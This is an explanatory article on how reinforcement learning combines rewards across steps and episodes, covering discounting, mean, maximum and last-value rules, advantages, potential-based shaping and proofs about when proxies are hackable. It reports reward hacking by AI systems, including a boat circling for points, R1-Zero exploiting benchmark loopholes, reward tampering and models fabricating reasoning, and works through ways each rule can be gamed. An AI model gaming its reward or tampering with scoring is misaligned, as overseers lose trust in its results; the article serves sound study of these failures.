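# How rewards are weighted across time steps and episodes in reinforcement learning, and what this does to learning and reward hacking

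## Rewards, returns and the choices that weight them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers have trained game-playing programs and robots this way for decades, and since 2022 AI developers have used it at scale on large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

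A single attempt usually yields many scores, and the designer must combine them into one number for the algorithm to increase. The standard way is to add them. The designer can also shrink the later scores before adding them, average the scores, or keep only the best, the worst or the last. The designer can then make some whole attempts count for more than others when the model is updated. These weighting choices matter because two systems that receive the same scores can end up behaving quite differently, and can find different ways of scoring well without doing the job.

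A policy is the rule that picks the next action, and is now usually a neural network. Each decision is a time step, and the number that follows it is the reward. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, such as a game of chess, an answer from a language model, or a long session in which the model calls tools and reads the results. The aggregation rule is the formula that combines an episode's rewards into a single number, called the return.

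*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to language models. The situation at each step is the prompt plus the text so far. The action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the episode is the whole answer, up to the marker that ends it or a length limit. The only randomness is in the model's choice of token, since the next situation is the old text plus that token. Some methods use longer time steps, such as a line of reasoning or a whole turn in a conversation.

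The textbook aggregation rule is the discounted sum:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. With γ = 1 the formula is a plain sum, and with γ = 0.5 a reward's weight halves with each step. A task that never ends needs a γ below 1, or the total could grow without limit. A language model's answer ends, so γ = 1 is safe, and Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models use it. Because chance affects the return from any one episode, training aims to raise a policy's average return, which is called its value.

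### Where the rewards come from

In language-model training, the score often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls this signal "at best a proxy objective". The main alternative is a verifier, a program or model that accepts or rejects a finished answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with an answer key or running a set of tests on code.

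When a reward is given matters as much as where it comes from. An outcome reward is a single reward for the finished episode, while a process reward is given for each intermediate step, usually by a trained process reward model. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) treats the outcome reward as a special case of the process reward in which every intermediate reward is zero.

Neither outcome rewards nor process rewards are plainly better. According to *VeriGate* (2026), outcome rewards are hard to cheat as long as the verifier is trustworthy, but they are sparse and don't show which steps helped. Process rewards give finer guidance, but they come from a learned judge that may be biased or exploitable. Early evidence for step-level supervision comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which compares reward models that differ only in their supervision. Those trained on step-level labels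 did better at every amount of training data. Checking final answers did worst, and the paper names false positives, where a solution passes the check though it should not, as that method's main weakness. However, the experiment tested how well the reward models learned to grade solutions. A reward model that grades well may still fail once a policy trains against it for long enough to find its mistakes.

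### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the intended objective stays flat or gets worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which covers only the case where the objective gets worse. It applies to a pair of reward functions: a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, and a proxy, which is used in training. The pair is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected return under the proxy while lowering it under the true reward.

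Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives a reward of 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner would prefer the latter. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores only the kitchen, no such reversal exists. Leaving something out is therefore sometimes harmless, but they prove that across all possible randomised policies, only trivial proxies avoid such reversals. The definition is strict because a single reversal between two policies makes a proxy unsafe, even if training would never move from one policy to the other.

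The best-known real case is a boat-racing game. The designers rewarded the boat for picking up items as well as for winning, and it learned to circle a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. The designers had chosen to reward each pickup. At least part of the problem came from summing the rewards, because the small ones, collected for long enough, added up to more than the reward for winning.

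*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a tool-use benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a variant trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The comparison covers one model family, and the survey treats it as only suggestive. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cites studies in which hacking learned in training carried over to reward tampering, where the model interferes with the scoring process itself.

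### Four episodes under six rules

Reward hacking can come from the aggregation rule as well as from a faulty reward. An example with invented numbers isolates the effect of the aggregation rule. Steady earns 2 on each of five steps. Peak earns 7 on its second step and nothing otherwise. Late earns 6 on its fifth and last step. Long earns 1 on each of twelve steps. The discounted column uses γ = 0.5 and gives the first step full weight.

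| Episode | Rewards | Sum | Discounted sum | Mean | Minimum | Maximum | Last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 3.875 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Peak | 0, 7, 0, 0, 0 | 7 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Late | 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 | 6 | 0.375 | 1.2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Long | 1 on each of 12 steps | 12 | 2.000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest | | Long | Steady | Steady | Steady | Peak | Late |

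Every episode wins under at least one rule. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with three routes through a toy environment, and lists tasks that suit the less usual rules. Drug discovery needs the single most effective compound, so the maximum fits. A self-driving car has to avoid the worst case, so the minimum fits. The average suits a task that runs indefinitely, where a reward next month is as good as one now. Any of the six winners is a hack only if the designer wanted something else.

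Someone gaming the sum would simply keep going. Long earns half as much per step as Steady and still wins, because the sum makes no charge for time. Padding and repetition pay under this rule, as does anything else that collects a small reward once more, which is roughly what the boat did. (If the rewards are penalties the incentive flips, and the cheapest trick is to end the episode at once.)

Discounting removes most of that incentive, since Long's last seven steps together add about 0.06 to its score. The exploit now is to collect early rewards and ignore what follows, since Late's reward of 6 has shrunk to 0.375. The strength of these effects depends on γ. At 0.94 Steady still scores higher than Long, but at 0.95 Long again scores higher, 9.19 to 9.05.

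Under the mean, every step increases the number that the total reward is divided by, so an agent can raise its return by stopping at the right moment. If Peak may quit after its second step, its average rises from 1.4 to 3.5 and it overtakes Steady without having done anything better. Skipping necessary but low-scoring work also raises the average. The minimum can be exploited in a similar way. An extra step can lower the worst reward but never raise it, so short, bland episodes are safe. Improving any step except the worst one leaves the return unchanged.

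When an episode is scored by its maximum reward, one good step is enough for a high score. Peak could idle through its other four steps, or do damage on them that earns no reward, and still score 7. Occasional scorer errors are a serious problem here, because a single overrated step can set the whole score, and a longer episode offers more chances of one. Scoring by the last value encourages an agent to neglect the work and then make the final step look good.

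With outcome rewards, the sum, the maximum and the last value are all the same number if every reward before the end is zero and the final one is not negative. Choosing among those three makes no difference until someone adds process rewards. Discounting still matters because it shrinks the final reward more for longer answers, which Yang and colleagues describe as an implicit preference for short ones. With γ = 0.999, a correct answer of 100 tokens scores about 0.91 and one of 1,000 tokens about 0.37. The weakness of the last value also remains. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a verifier which checks only final answers encourages models to guess, fabricate supporting reasoning or misuse tools.

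### From a return to a change in the model

A return only ranks episodes. To learn from it, the algorithm has to change the network's parameters, the very many adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. The usual tool is the policy gradient, and for one action the update is proportional to

Aₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in situation sₜ. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction to move the parameters to increase the logarithm of that probability fastest. The advantage Aₜ is how much better the action or episode scored than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the action more likely next time, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger advantage has a larger effect.

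The logarithm makes the gradient practical to estimate. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the expected return, which is the sum of the returns of all possible episodes, each weighted by its probability. Nobody can compute that sum for a language model. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the sum can be written as an average over episodes, which an algorithm can estimate by running the policy.

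If every reward is 0 or 1 and there is no baseline, only correct answers update the policy, so progress depends heavily on which answers happened to be sampled. A baseline gives a steadier signal by comparing each answer's reward with what is normal for that prompt. Older methods train a second network, a critic, to predict this baseline. For a language model, the critic has to be about as large as the policy, and according to Shen and colleagues it becomes unstable when rewards are sparse.

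The average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt can replace a critic's estimate as the baseline. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) describes the common method, which is to sample a batch of prompts, generate several answers to each, have a verifier mark every answer 0 or 1, and update the model on the normalised marks. If the model writes eight answers to a problem and two are right, the mean mark is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. A variant compares each answer with the average of the other seven, which gives 0.857 and −0.286. These advantages are 8/7 times as large, so the direction of the update does not change. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

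If the four episodes in the table are a group of attempts at one task, their mean return under the sum is 8.75, and the advantages are +3.25 for Long, +1.25 for Steady, −1.75 for Peak and −2.75 for Late. Under the maximum, the mean is 4 and every advantage changes sign, to −3 for Long, −2 for Steady, +3 for Peak and +2 for Late, even though the rewards are the same.

### Steps, episodes, and what a new weight changes

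This procedure applies weights at two points. Within an episode, the aggregation rule determines which steps count towards the return. Between episodes, the conversion of returns into advantages determines which attempts change the model most. An algorithm could use a plain sum inside each episode and then learn only from the best attempt in the group, or it could take the maximum inside each episode and treat all attempts alike. Both are peak-weighted, meaning the highest score gets most or all of the weight, but they reward different things. With the maximum, bad steps don't lower an episode's return, whereas learning only from the best attempt discards the other attempts but still requires the best one to have a high total.

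In the common group method, as Shen and colleagues note, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so the decisive step in a proof gets the same multiplier as a comma. All the deliberate weighting is between answers and between prompts, but the weights also depend on the implementation. Heckel and colleagues distinguish implementations that count every answer equally from those that count every prompt or every token equally. If every answer counts equally, a token in a 1,000-token answer has a tenth of the weight of one in a 100-token answer.

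A new weight can change the objective, so that a different policy becomes the best one, or it can leave the objective alone and change only how training approaches it. Ignoring past rewards does the second. In Peak, the action at step 3 cannot have caused the 7 at step 2, so it seems wrong to credit it with that reward. Shen and colleagues prove that dropping the earlier rewards changes the noise in the updates but not the expected update. Those rewards are already a fixed number when the policy chooses an action. A fixed number times the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the actions the policy might choose, because probabilities must add up to 1 and raising some lowers others. For the same reason, subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the expected update unchanged. The argument about past rewards requires a return that is a past part plus a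 future part, so it does not apply when the return is a maximum instead of a sum.

Moving γ from 1 to 0.5, by contrast, changes the objective. It made Steady the best choice instead of Long, and more training under the new rule would not reverse that. The difference matters for reward hacking because a change that affects only how the model learns cannot make a bad policy optimal if it wasn't already, though it may lead the model to an existing loophole sooner.

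The same symbol, γ, can appear in both roles. Shen and colleagues observe that some implementations of training from human feedback leave the final reward undiscounted but use a γ slightly below 1 in the formula that estimates advantages, to control noise in long answers. This is meant to change how the model learns without changing its objective, but the separation is imperfect because the lower γ biases the estimates slightly towards the near future.

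Weights between prompts can also change the objective. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that with pass/fail rewards, several popular algorithms maximise an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer, rather than the probability itself. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation has this effect. The transformation doesn't change which policy is best for a single prompt, but with many prompts it changes the trade-offs between them. One weighting listed in *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) multiplies each prompt's update by 1/p, where p is the model's success rate on that prompt, which amounts to maximising the logarithm of p. Raising the success rate on one prompt from 1% to 2% then counts as much as raising it on another from 50% to 100%, whereas under a plain average the second improvement counts fifty times as much as the first.

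## Proofs about which changes of weight alter the best behaviour

For a summed return, mathematicians have largely worked out which changes do not affect the best policy. Their results concern how policies rank by average return, not how quickly training finds the best one.

### Multiplying and adding

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change how policies rank. If one policy averages 12 and another 10, tripling every reward makes the averages 36 and 30, and the first policy is still ahead. Doubling only the rewards for speed may change the ranking, because it makes speed count for more relative to everything else. A uniform factor can still affect training, because rewards a hundred times larger give updates a hundred times larger. This can make training unstable unless the algorithm divides the factor out, as group normalisation does.

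Adding a constant to the reward at every step adds T times that constant to the return of an episode with T steps. If all episodes are equally long, every return changes by the same amount, so the ranking of returns stays the same. Otherwise, a positive constant favours longer episodes and a negative one favours shorter episodes, which can change the ranking.

In an example task, an agent can reach a goal with a reward of 10 in 5 steps, wander until the 20-step limit, or quit after one step.

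| Added to each step | Finish in 5 steps | Stall for 20 steps | Quit after 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 15 | 20 | 1 |
| −3 | −5 | −60 | −3 |

A bonus of 1 per step makes stalling the best policy, and a penalty of 3 per step makes quitting the best. Finishing is best only while the constant lies between −2.5 and about 0.67. A penalty of 1 is safe here, and even useful, since it favours a 5-step route over a 7-step one. But the safe range depends on the difficulty of the task. If the goal takes 15 steps, the same penalty gives −5 for finishing and −1 for quitting. A designer who tunes a time penalty on easy tasks can therefore produce an agent that quits on hard ones.

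Adding a constant b to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best in a task that never ends, because with γ below 1 it adds b/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy. The same holds in a task that does end if the designer treats the end as a state that repeats forever and gives a reward of b at every step. The agent then can't avoid a penalty by stopping early or collect extra bonuses by stalling.

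### Potential-based shaping

Many tasks give a reward only at the goal, so an untrained agent may act for a long time without receiving any. Designers often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, it rode in circles. Suppose the reward is 1 per metre and each lap takes the agent 10 metres closer to the goal and then 10 metres further away. The agent then gains 10 per lap without ever having to reach the goal.

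Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs of this sort to the form of the added reward, and found a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. For a move from s to s′ the agent then receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

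Over an episode that starts in s₀ and ends in s_T after T steps, the added terms have the discounted sum

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice in the sum, with opposite signs and the same power of γ, so these terms cancel. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent cannot influence where it starts, so the extra reward changes the value of every policy by the same amount.

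For the cyclist with γ = 1, the 10 metres of approach earn 10 and the 10 metres of retreat lose 10, so a lap earns nothing. When γ is below 1, rewarding the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) can make it profitable to go back and forth, which is why the formula includes γ. Suppose γ = 0.9. Under the plain difference, a step from potential 0 to potential 1 earns 1. The step back loses 1 but comes one step later, so it counts as only 0.9, and the agent gains 0.1 from the two steps. With the correct formula, the step forward earns 0.9 and the step back loses 1, which is discounted to 0.9, so the two cancel. A loop that starts from some other potential may show a gain or a loss, but the rest of the episode cancels it because the formula's total over the episode is fixed.

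The condition about endings is easy to break. If a time limit cuts off the episode and the designer forgets to set the final potential to zero, the agent keeps γᵀΦ(s_T). An agent that hovers near the goal until time runs out would then be rewarded for being close.

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward can make a bad policy optimal in some environment unless the designer makes further assumptions about the environment. Such a reward can still be safe in a particular task. The penalty of 1 per step, for example, was safe when the goal was 5 steps away, but it stopped being safe when the numbers in the task changed. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by characterising the full set of transformations that preserve the optimal policies.

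The potential can be any function of the state, so even a badly chosen one doesn't change which policy is best, though it can affect learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora studied learners that keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each situation. He proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values already include the potential. Shaping therefore acts as a first guess at the Q-values, which can speed up learning or slow it down depending on how good the guess is. Shaping preserves the best policy even when the original reward is flawed, so if that policy was a reward hack before shaping, it still is afterwards.

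### Changing the discount factor

Changing only γ can change the best behaviour. Suppose an agent can have 5 now or 10 after ten more steps. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁰ = 3.49, so the agent should take the 5. With γ = 0.95, the later reward is worth 5.99, so the agent should wait. The best choice switches where γ¹⁰ = 5/10, at γ ≈ 0.933.

For a delay of 100 steps, the switch comes at a γ of about 0.993, and for 1,000 steps at about 0.9993. So in long episodes, a difference in the third or fourth decimal place of γ can change what the agent does. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that moving γ from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value of a constant, endless stream of rewards by over 10%. The stream is worth its reward per step multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), and this multiplier rises from 100 to about 111.

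The effect of γ also depends on how long a step is, because rewards are discounted once per step. A robot that makes ten decisions a second with γ = 0.99 gives a reward one second away about 90% of full weight. If an engineer speeds the controller up to a hundred decisions a second and leaves γ alone, that weight falls to about 37%, which changes the objective even though the rewards are the same.

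Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, interpret γ as describing an agent that dies with probability 1 − γ at each step and doesn't care what happens afterwards. With γ = 0.99, such an agent lives about 100 steps on average and would rather have a reward of 5 now than 10 a hundred steps later. If the real task carries no such risk, discounting makes the agent behave as though it did. They also describe not discounting and instead building any risk or penalty for delay into the environment. That allows for more complicated preferences about time, but the designer loses an explicit parameter for how short-sighted the agent should be.

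### Why the standard schedule is geometric

Discounting by powers of γ is called geometric. The main argument for it over weights such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 is that an agent with geometric weights sticks to its plans.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who chooses the best way to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time and can revise the plan at any later date. Strotz assumed that nothing unexpected happens, so any change of plan comes from the discounting alone. He proved that the person will generally abandon the original plan unless the weight on a delay of t is γᵗ for some constant γ, which is geometric discounting. With these weights, two rewards d steps apart always have weights in the ratio γᵈ, whether the earlier one is a day or a year away. Both weights grow by the same factor as the dates approach, so the preference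 between the rewards does not change.

Non-geometric discounting can reverse a preference between two rewards as they get closer. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + κt), reproduces this. With κ = 1, the $110 is initially worth 110/32 = 3.44 and the $100 is worth 100/31 = 3.23, so the $110 is preferred. Thirty days later they are worth 110/2 = 55 and 100, so the $100 is preferred. A geometric discounter can't make both choices, because it takes the $110 both times if its daily γ is above about 0.91 and the $100 both times if γ is below that.

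The reversal can leave an agent with no reward at all. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent can collect a reward of 1/2 immediately, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two steps, and so on. Consider an agent that counts the current reward and the next one in full and ignores everything later. At the first step it plans to wait once and collect 2/3. At the second step it could collect the 2/3, but waiting once more would give 3/4, so it waits again. The same thing happens at every later step, so it never collects anything. For an agent that discounts geometrically with γ = 0.9, the discounted values of waiting zero, one, two or three steps are 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.5832. It plans to wait two steps, then does so and collects the reward.

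The trap only arises for an agent that recalculates its plan at every step, using a window that moves forward with it. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead do this, though Lattimore and Hutter think it rarely causes serious trouble because few strategic games have such a reward structure. A policy trained to maximise one return, measured from the start of the episode, avoids the trap because training evaluates the whole course of action with one set of weights, and no later step replans with different ones.

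Strotz distinguished between weighting a date by its distance from the present and weighting it because of the date itself. His example of the second was champagne on his birthday, which might deserve extra weight however near or far the birthday is. Lattimore and Hutter built on this distinction by letting the agent use a new list of weights at each age. They proved that its plans stay consistent in all environments if and only if each new list is the original list multiplied by a constant, over the steps that remain. If the weights depend only on delay, the ratio between neighbouring weights must therefore be the same everywhere, which makes the schedule geometric.

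Weights tied to the step number avoid that restriction. An agent that counts every reward up to step 20 equally and ignores the rest is consistent, and so is one that gives step 20 ten times the weight of the others. The weights can also fall as 1/t², where t is the step number counted from when the agent starts. At step 1 the next step has a quarter of the current step's weight, and at step 100 it has 98%, so the agent becomes more patient over time and still never revises a plan. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends a schedule with this kind of growing horizon. A designer can therefore make late steps count for more without causing inconsistency, as long as each weight is tied to a fixed step of the episode.

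Small departures from consistency cause limited loss. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss by the total amount the weights shift from one step to the next, so rounding errors in γ, for instance, do little harm.

### Axioms for a discounted sum

Requiring consistency narrows the choice of schedule but assumes that rewards should be added up. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) objects that standard discounting follows neither from rationality nor from how people behave. Economists adopted it because it was tractable, and Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary. Later work has tried to improve on this by starting from preferences between outcomes and asking what conditions (axioms) they must meet for a sum of rewards to represent them.

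*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) begins with four classical axioms about a designer's preferences. The designer can compare any two options, and the preferences never run in a circle. If A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C (independence). If B lies between A and C, then some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when each option can be given a number, called its utility, so that ranking gambles by their average utility matches the preferences.

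That already yields a reward of sorts, because the reward for a step can be the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. The trouble is that this reward may depend on everything that has happened since the beginning. To get one that depends only on the latest observation and action, known as a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom. Put the same step x in front of two different histories, and the gap between their utilities shrinks by a factor γ(x), which depends only on x. The five axioms together hold exactly when utility has the form

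u(x followed by h) = r(x) + γ(x) × u(h)

Here h is the rest of the history, r(x) is the reward for the step, and γ(x) lies between 0 and 1. Applying the formula repeatedly gives a discounted sum. Multiplying the reward by a positive factor is the only way to change it without changing the preferences. Shaping doesn't preserve the preferences because they also cover histories that stop partway, where a non-zero potential would be left over.

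The axioms support a more general formula than the textbook one, since γ(x) can vary from step to step. A constant γ is a special case, and so is the plain sum, where γ(x) is always 1. With the plain sum, the designer does not care which of two histories is delayed by a given step, even if one is far better than the other.

Pitis reached a similar conclusion from seven axioms. The most important is dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to rank two future policies the same way just before an action as just after it. His discount factor also depends on the state and the action, and it may sometimes exceed 1, as long as the weight on the distant future eventually shrinks toward zero.

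His main example is a walker beside a cliff with three parallel paths. Walking forever is worth 50 on the high path, 0 on the middle path and 100 on the low path. The walker can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. These values don't seem irrational, and they satisfy all seven axioms, but no fixed γ fits them. If γ is 0.9 and the rewards are chosen to match the best course of action, the high path comes out at −30 and the middle path at −20, which is the wrong order.

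Pitis proved that for any γ below 1 there is a reward function that gives the best policy its correct value. In principle, a designer can therefore undo a change of γ by rewriting the rewards, but must already know the optimal values to calculate the new rewards. Also, only the best policy is guaranteed its correct value, so the other policies may still be ranked wrongly, as in the cliff example. This is a serious limitation because an agent that never finds the best policy has to choose among the others.

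Some reasonable goals violate the axioms. Suppose the goal is to maximize a factory's output while keeping average damage at or below 1. Plan A yields output 5 and damage 1, and plan B yields output 10 and damage 2, so only A is allowed. Mixing each plan half and half with shutting down, which yields 0 of both, gives an average output of 2.5 for A and 5 for B. Both mixtures are within the damage limit, so B's is better. This reverses the preference between A and B, which the independence axiom forbids. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such constraints can also violate continuity.

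Aversion to risk causes a different problem. In the paper's example, the agent receives a random first reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the designer dislikes variation in the total strongly enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. An agent that sees only its current situation cannot follow this policy, because it cannot remember the first reward. Adding that reward to the state solves the problem.

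*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves more generally that some tasks have no Markov reward that captures them, though efficient algorithms can determine whether a task has one and, if so, construct it. In one task without such a reward, the agent has the same two actions available in each of two situations, and the designer accepts either policy that chooses different actions in the two. A reward for single steps cannot require the action in one situation to differ from the action in the other. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to their fifth axiom, and here too adding information to the state fixes it.

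These objections differ in force. Missing memory is a fault in the designer's description of the task, and adding information fixes it. Someone who insists on a hard limit on damage, however, has to reject at least one of the classical axioms. Bowling and colleagues are less troubled by the evidence that people often choose irrationally, because a person can have a coherent goal and still pursue it badly.

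### When a reweighted reward is hackable

Most of these results guarantee only that the best policy stays the same. Skalse and colleagues considered a stronger requirement, that no change of policy that improves the proxy reward makes the true reward worse. Their theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, Markov rewards, and the same γ for both reward functions. It also requires the set of policies to contain an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and all policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities.

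Under these conditions, if two reward functions are unhackable and neither assigns the same value to every policy in the set, they must rank all the policies identically. A proxy therefore cannot omit some of the true reward's distinctions between policies while preserving the rest.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the expected discounted number of visits. A reward function is therefore like a direction in the space of visit counts, and policies further along it have higher value. Inside an open set, a small enough step in any direction stays in the set. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small step raises the value under one and lowers it under the other, so they rank the policies at the two ends of the step in opposite order.

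The set of all policies contains an open set, and so does the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy score. The result therefore still holds if we ignore policies that score badly under the proxy. It also holds if we consider only policies that are nearly, but not completely, deterministic. The result changes only for special sets, in particular finite ones such as the set of all fully deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, on these finite sets, every reward function has at least one non-trivial unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently. The partner treats some policies as equal that the original function ranks one above another.

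We can treat the original reward as the true reward and a reweighted version as the proxy. Positive scaling and potential-based shaping never reverse the order of two policies, because both preserve the entire ranking. Any reweighting that changes the ranking reverses the order of at least two policies, unless it ranks all policies equally.

In the cleaning robot example, a small change is enough to create a reversal. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, and the designer sets all three weights to 1. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, there is no reversal, because any two rooms are worth more to the owner than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, there is a reversal, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 2 under the proxy and cleaning only the kitchen scores 1, but the owner gets 2.5 from the first and 3 from the second.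 Randomness creates a reversal even with the original values. Cleaning the attic for certain scores 1 under the proxy, and cleaning the kitchen with probability 0.6 scores 0.6 on average, but the owner gets 1 from the attic and an average of 1.2 from the kitchen.

The theorem also covers weights on time steps if the state includes the step number, because the designer can then write each step's weight into its reward. For example, counting late steps double is the same as doubling the reward in states with late step numbers.

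The theorem proves that a reversal exists but does not measure the harm, which may be trivial. The definition also counts cases where the proxy misses a very good outcome, even one that training is unlikely to reach. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change. They suggest that later work allow small reversals and weight reversals by how likely training is to encounter them. Until then, they advise limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and checking a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it.

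The theorem does not automatically apply to large language models. There are far more possible texts than parameters in the network, so the network can't make every small change to its action probabilities independently, and its possible policies need not contain an open set. The proof that every imperfect proxy is hackable therefore doesn't carry over, but that is no reason to think a particular proxy is safe. The proof also requires the return to be a sum. The value of an episode's best, worst or last reward is not generally a weighted sum of visits to the original states, so the proof does not cover those rules as it stands.

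## Proofs about objectives based on the peak, the worst step or the end

Most learning algorithms, like the proof about visit counts, rely on the return being a sum of rewards. A designer who scores an episode by its best, worst or last reward therefore needs another way to train the agent, and needs to know which parts of the episode don't affect the new return.

### Learning one step at a time

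Many algorithms don't wait for an episode to end. They keep an estimate V(s) of the return to expect from each state s, and correct it after every step with the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over all random outcomes. If the next reward averages 2, the next state is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, then the current state is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11.

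The equation relies on two properties of addition. First, the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so a single number can summarize the future rewards from each state. Second, past rewards add the same amount to every option, so the agent can ignore them when it chooses.

In 2006 Quah and Quek proposed a similar rule for the maximum. Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning*, developed the idea for drug discovery, where a search may pass through an excellent molecule and end on a worse one. They replaced the addition in the equation for Q-values with a maximum:

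Q(s, a) = E[max(r, γQ(s′, a′))]

They also proved that learning converges. Each round of updates shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous size, so every starting guess leads to the same final values.

Gottipati and colleagues tested the rule on a small grid of gold mines with no randomness. The bottom row gives the highest total, 27.5, but no single reward above 6. The top row totals 26.8 and includes a reward of 9. In all ten runs, ordinary Q-learning settled on the bottom row and the maximum version on the top row. The maximum version also earned lower totals early in training. They attribute this to the agent crossing squares with a penalty of 8 to get from the bottom row to the top, since a penalty does not lower the best reward.

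### Why the simple rule fails under chance

Suppose an agent has just received a reward of 1, and its next reward will be 0 or 2 with equal odds. The larger of the two rewards is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so the expected maximum is 1.5. But the simple rule averages the next reward first, which gives 1, and then takes the larger of 1 and 1, so the result is 1 instead of 1.5.

That would be the right answer in a different game, where the agent can keep the current reward only by stopping at once, so it has to choose between a certain 1 and a gamble worth 1 on average. An agent scored by its maximum reward keeps the 1 even if it takes the gamble.

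*To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) shows that the simple rule can also rank policies wrongly. In its example, the agent first receives 6. One policy then earns 12 or 0 and the other earns 9 or 7, each with equal odds. The expected maximum is 9 for the first policy, because the maximum is still 6 when it earns 0, and 8 for the second. The simple rule values them at 6 and 8, so it prefers the worse one. It never overestimates, since the maximum of an average cannot exceed the average of the maximum, but it underestimates some policies more than others. The convergence proof doesn't prevent this error, because the values that the estimates converge to are themselves wrong.

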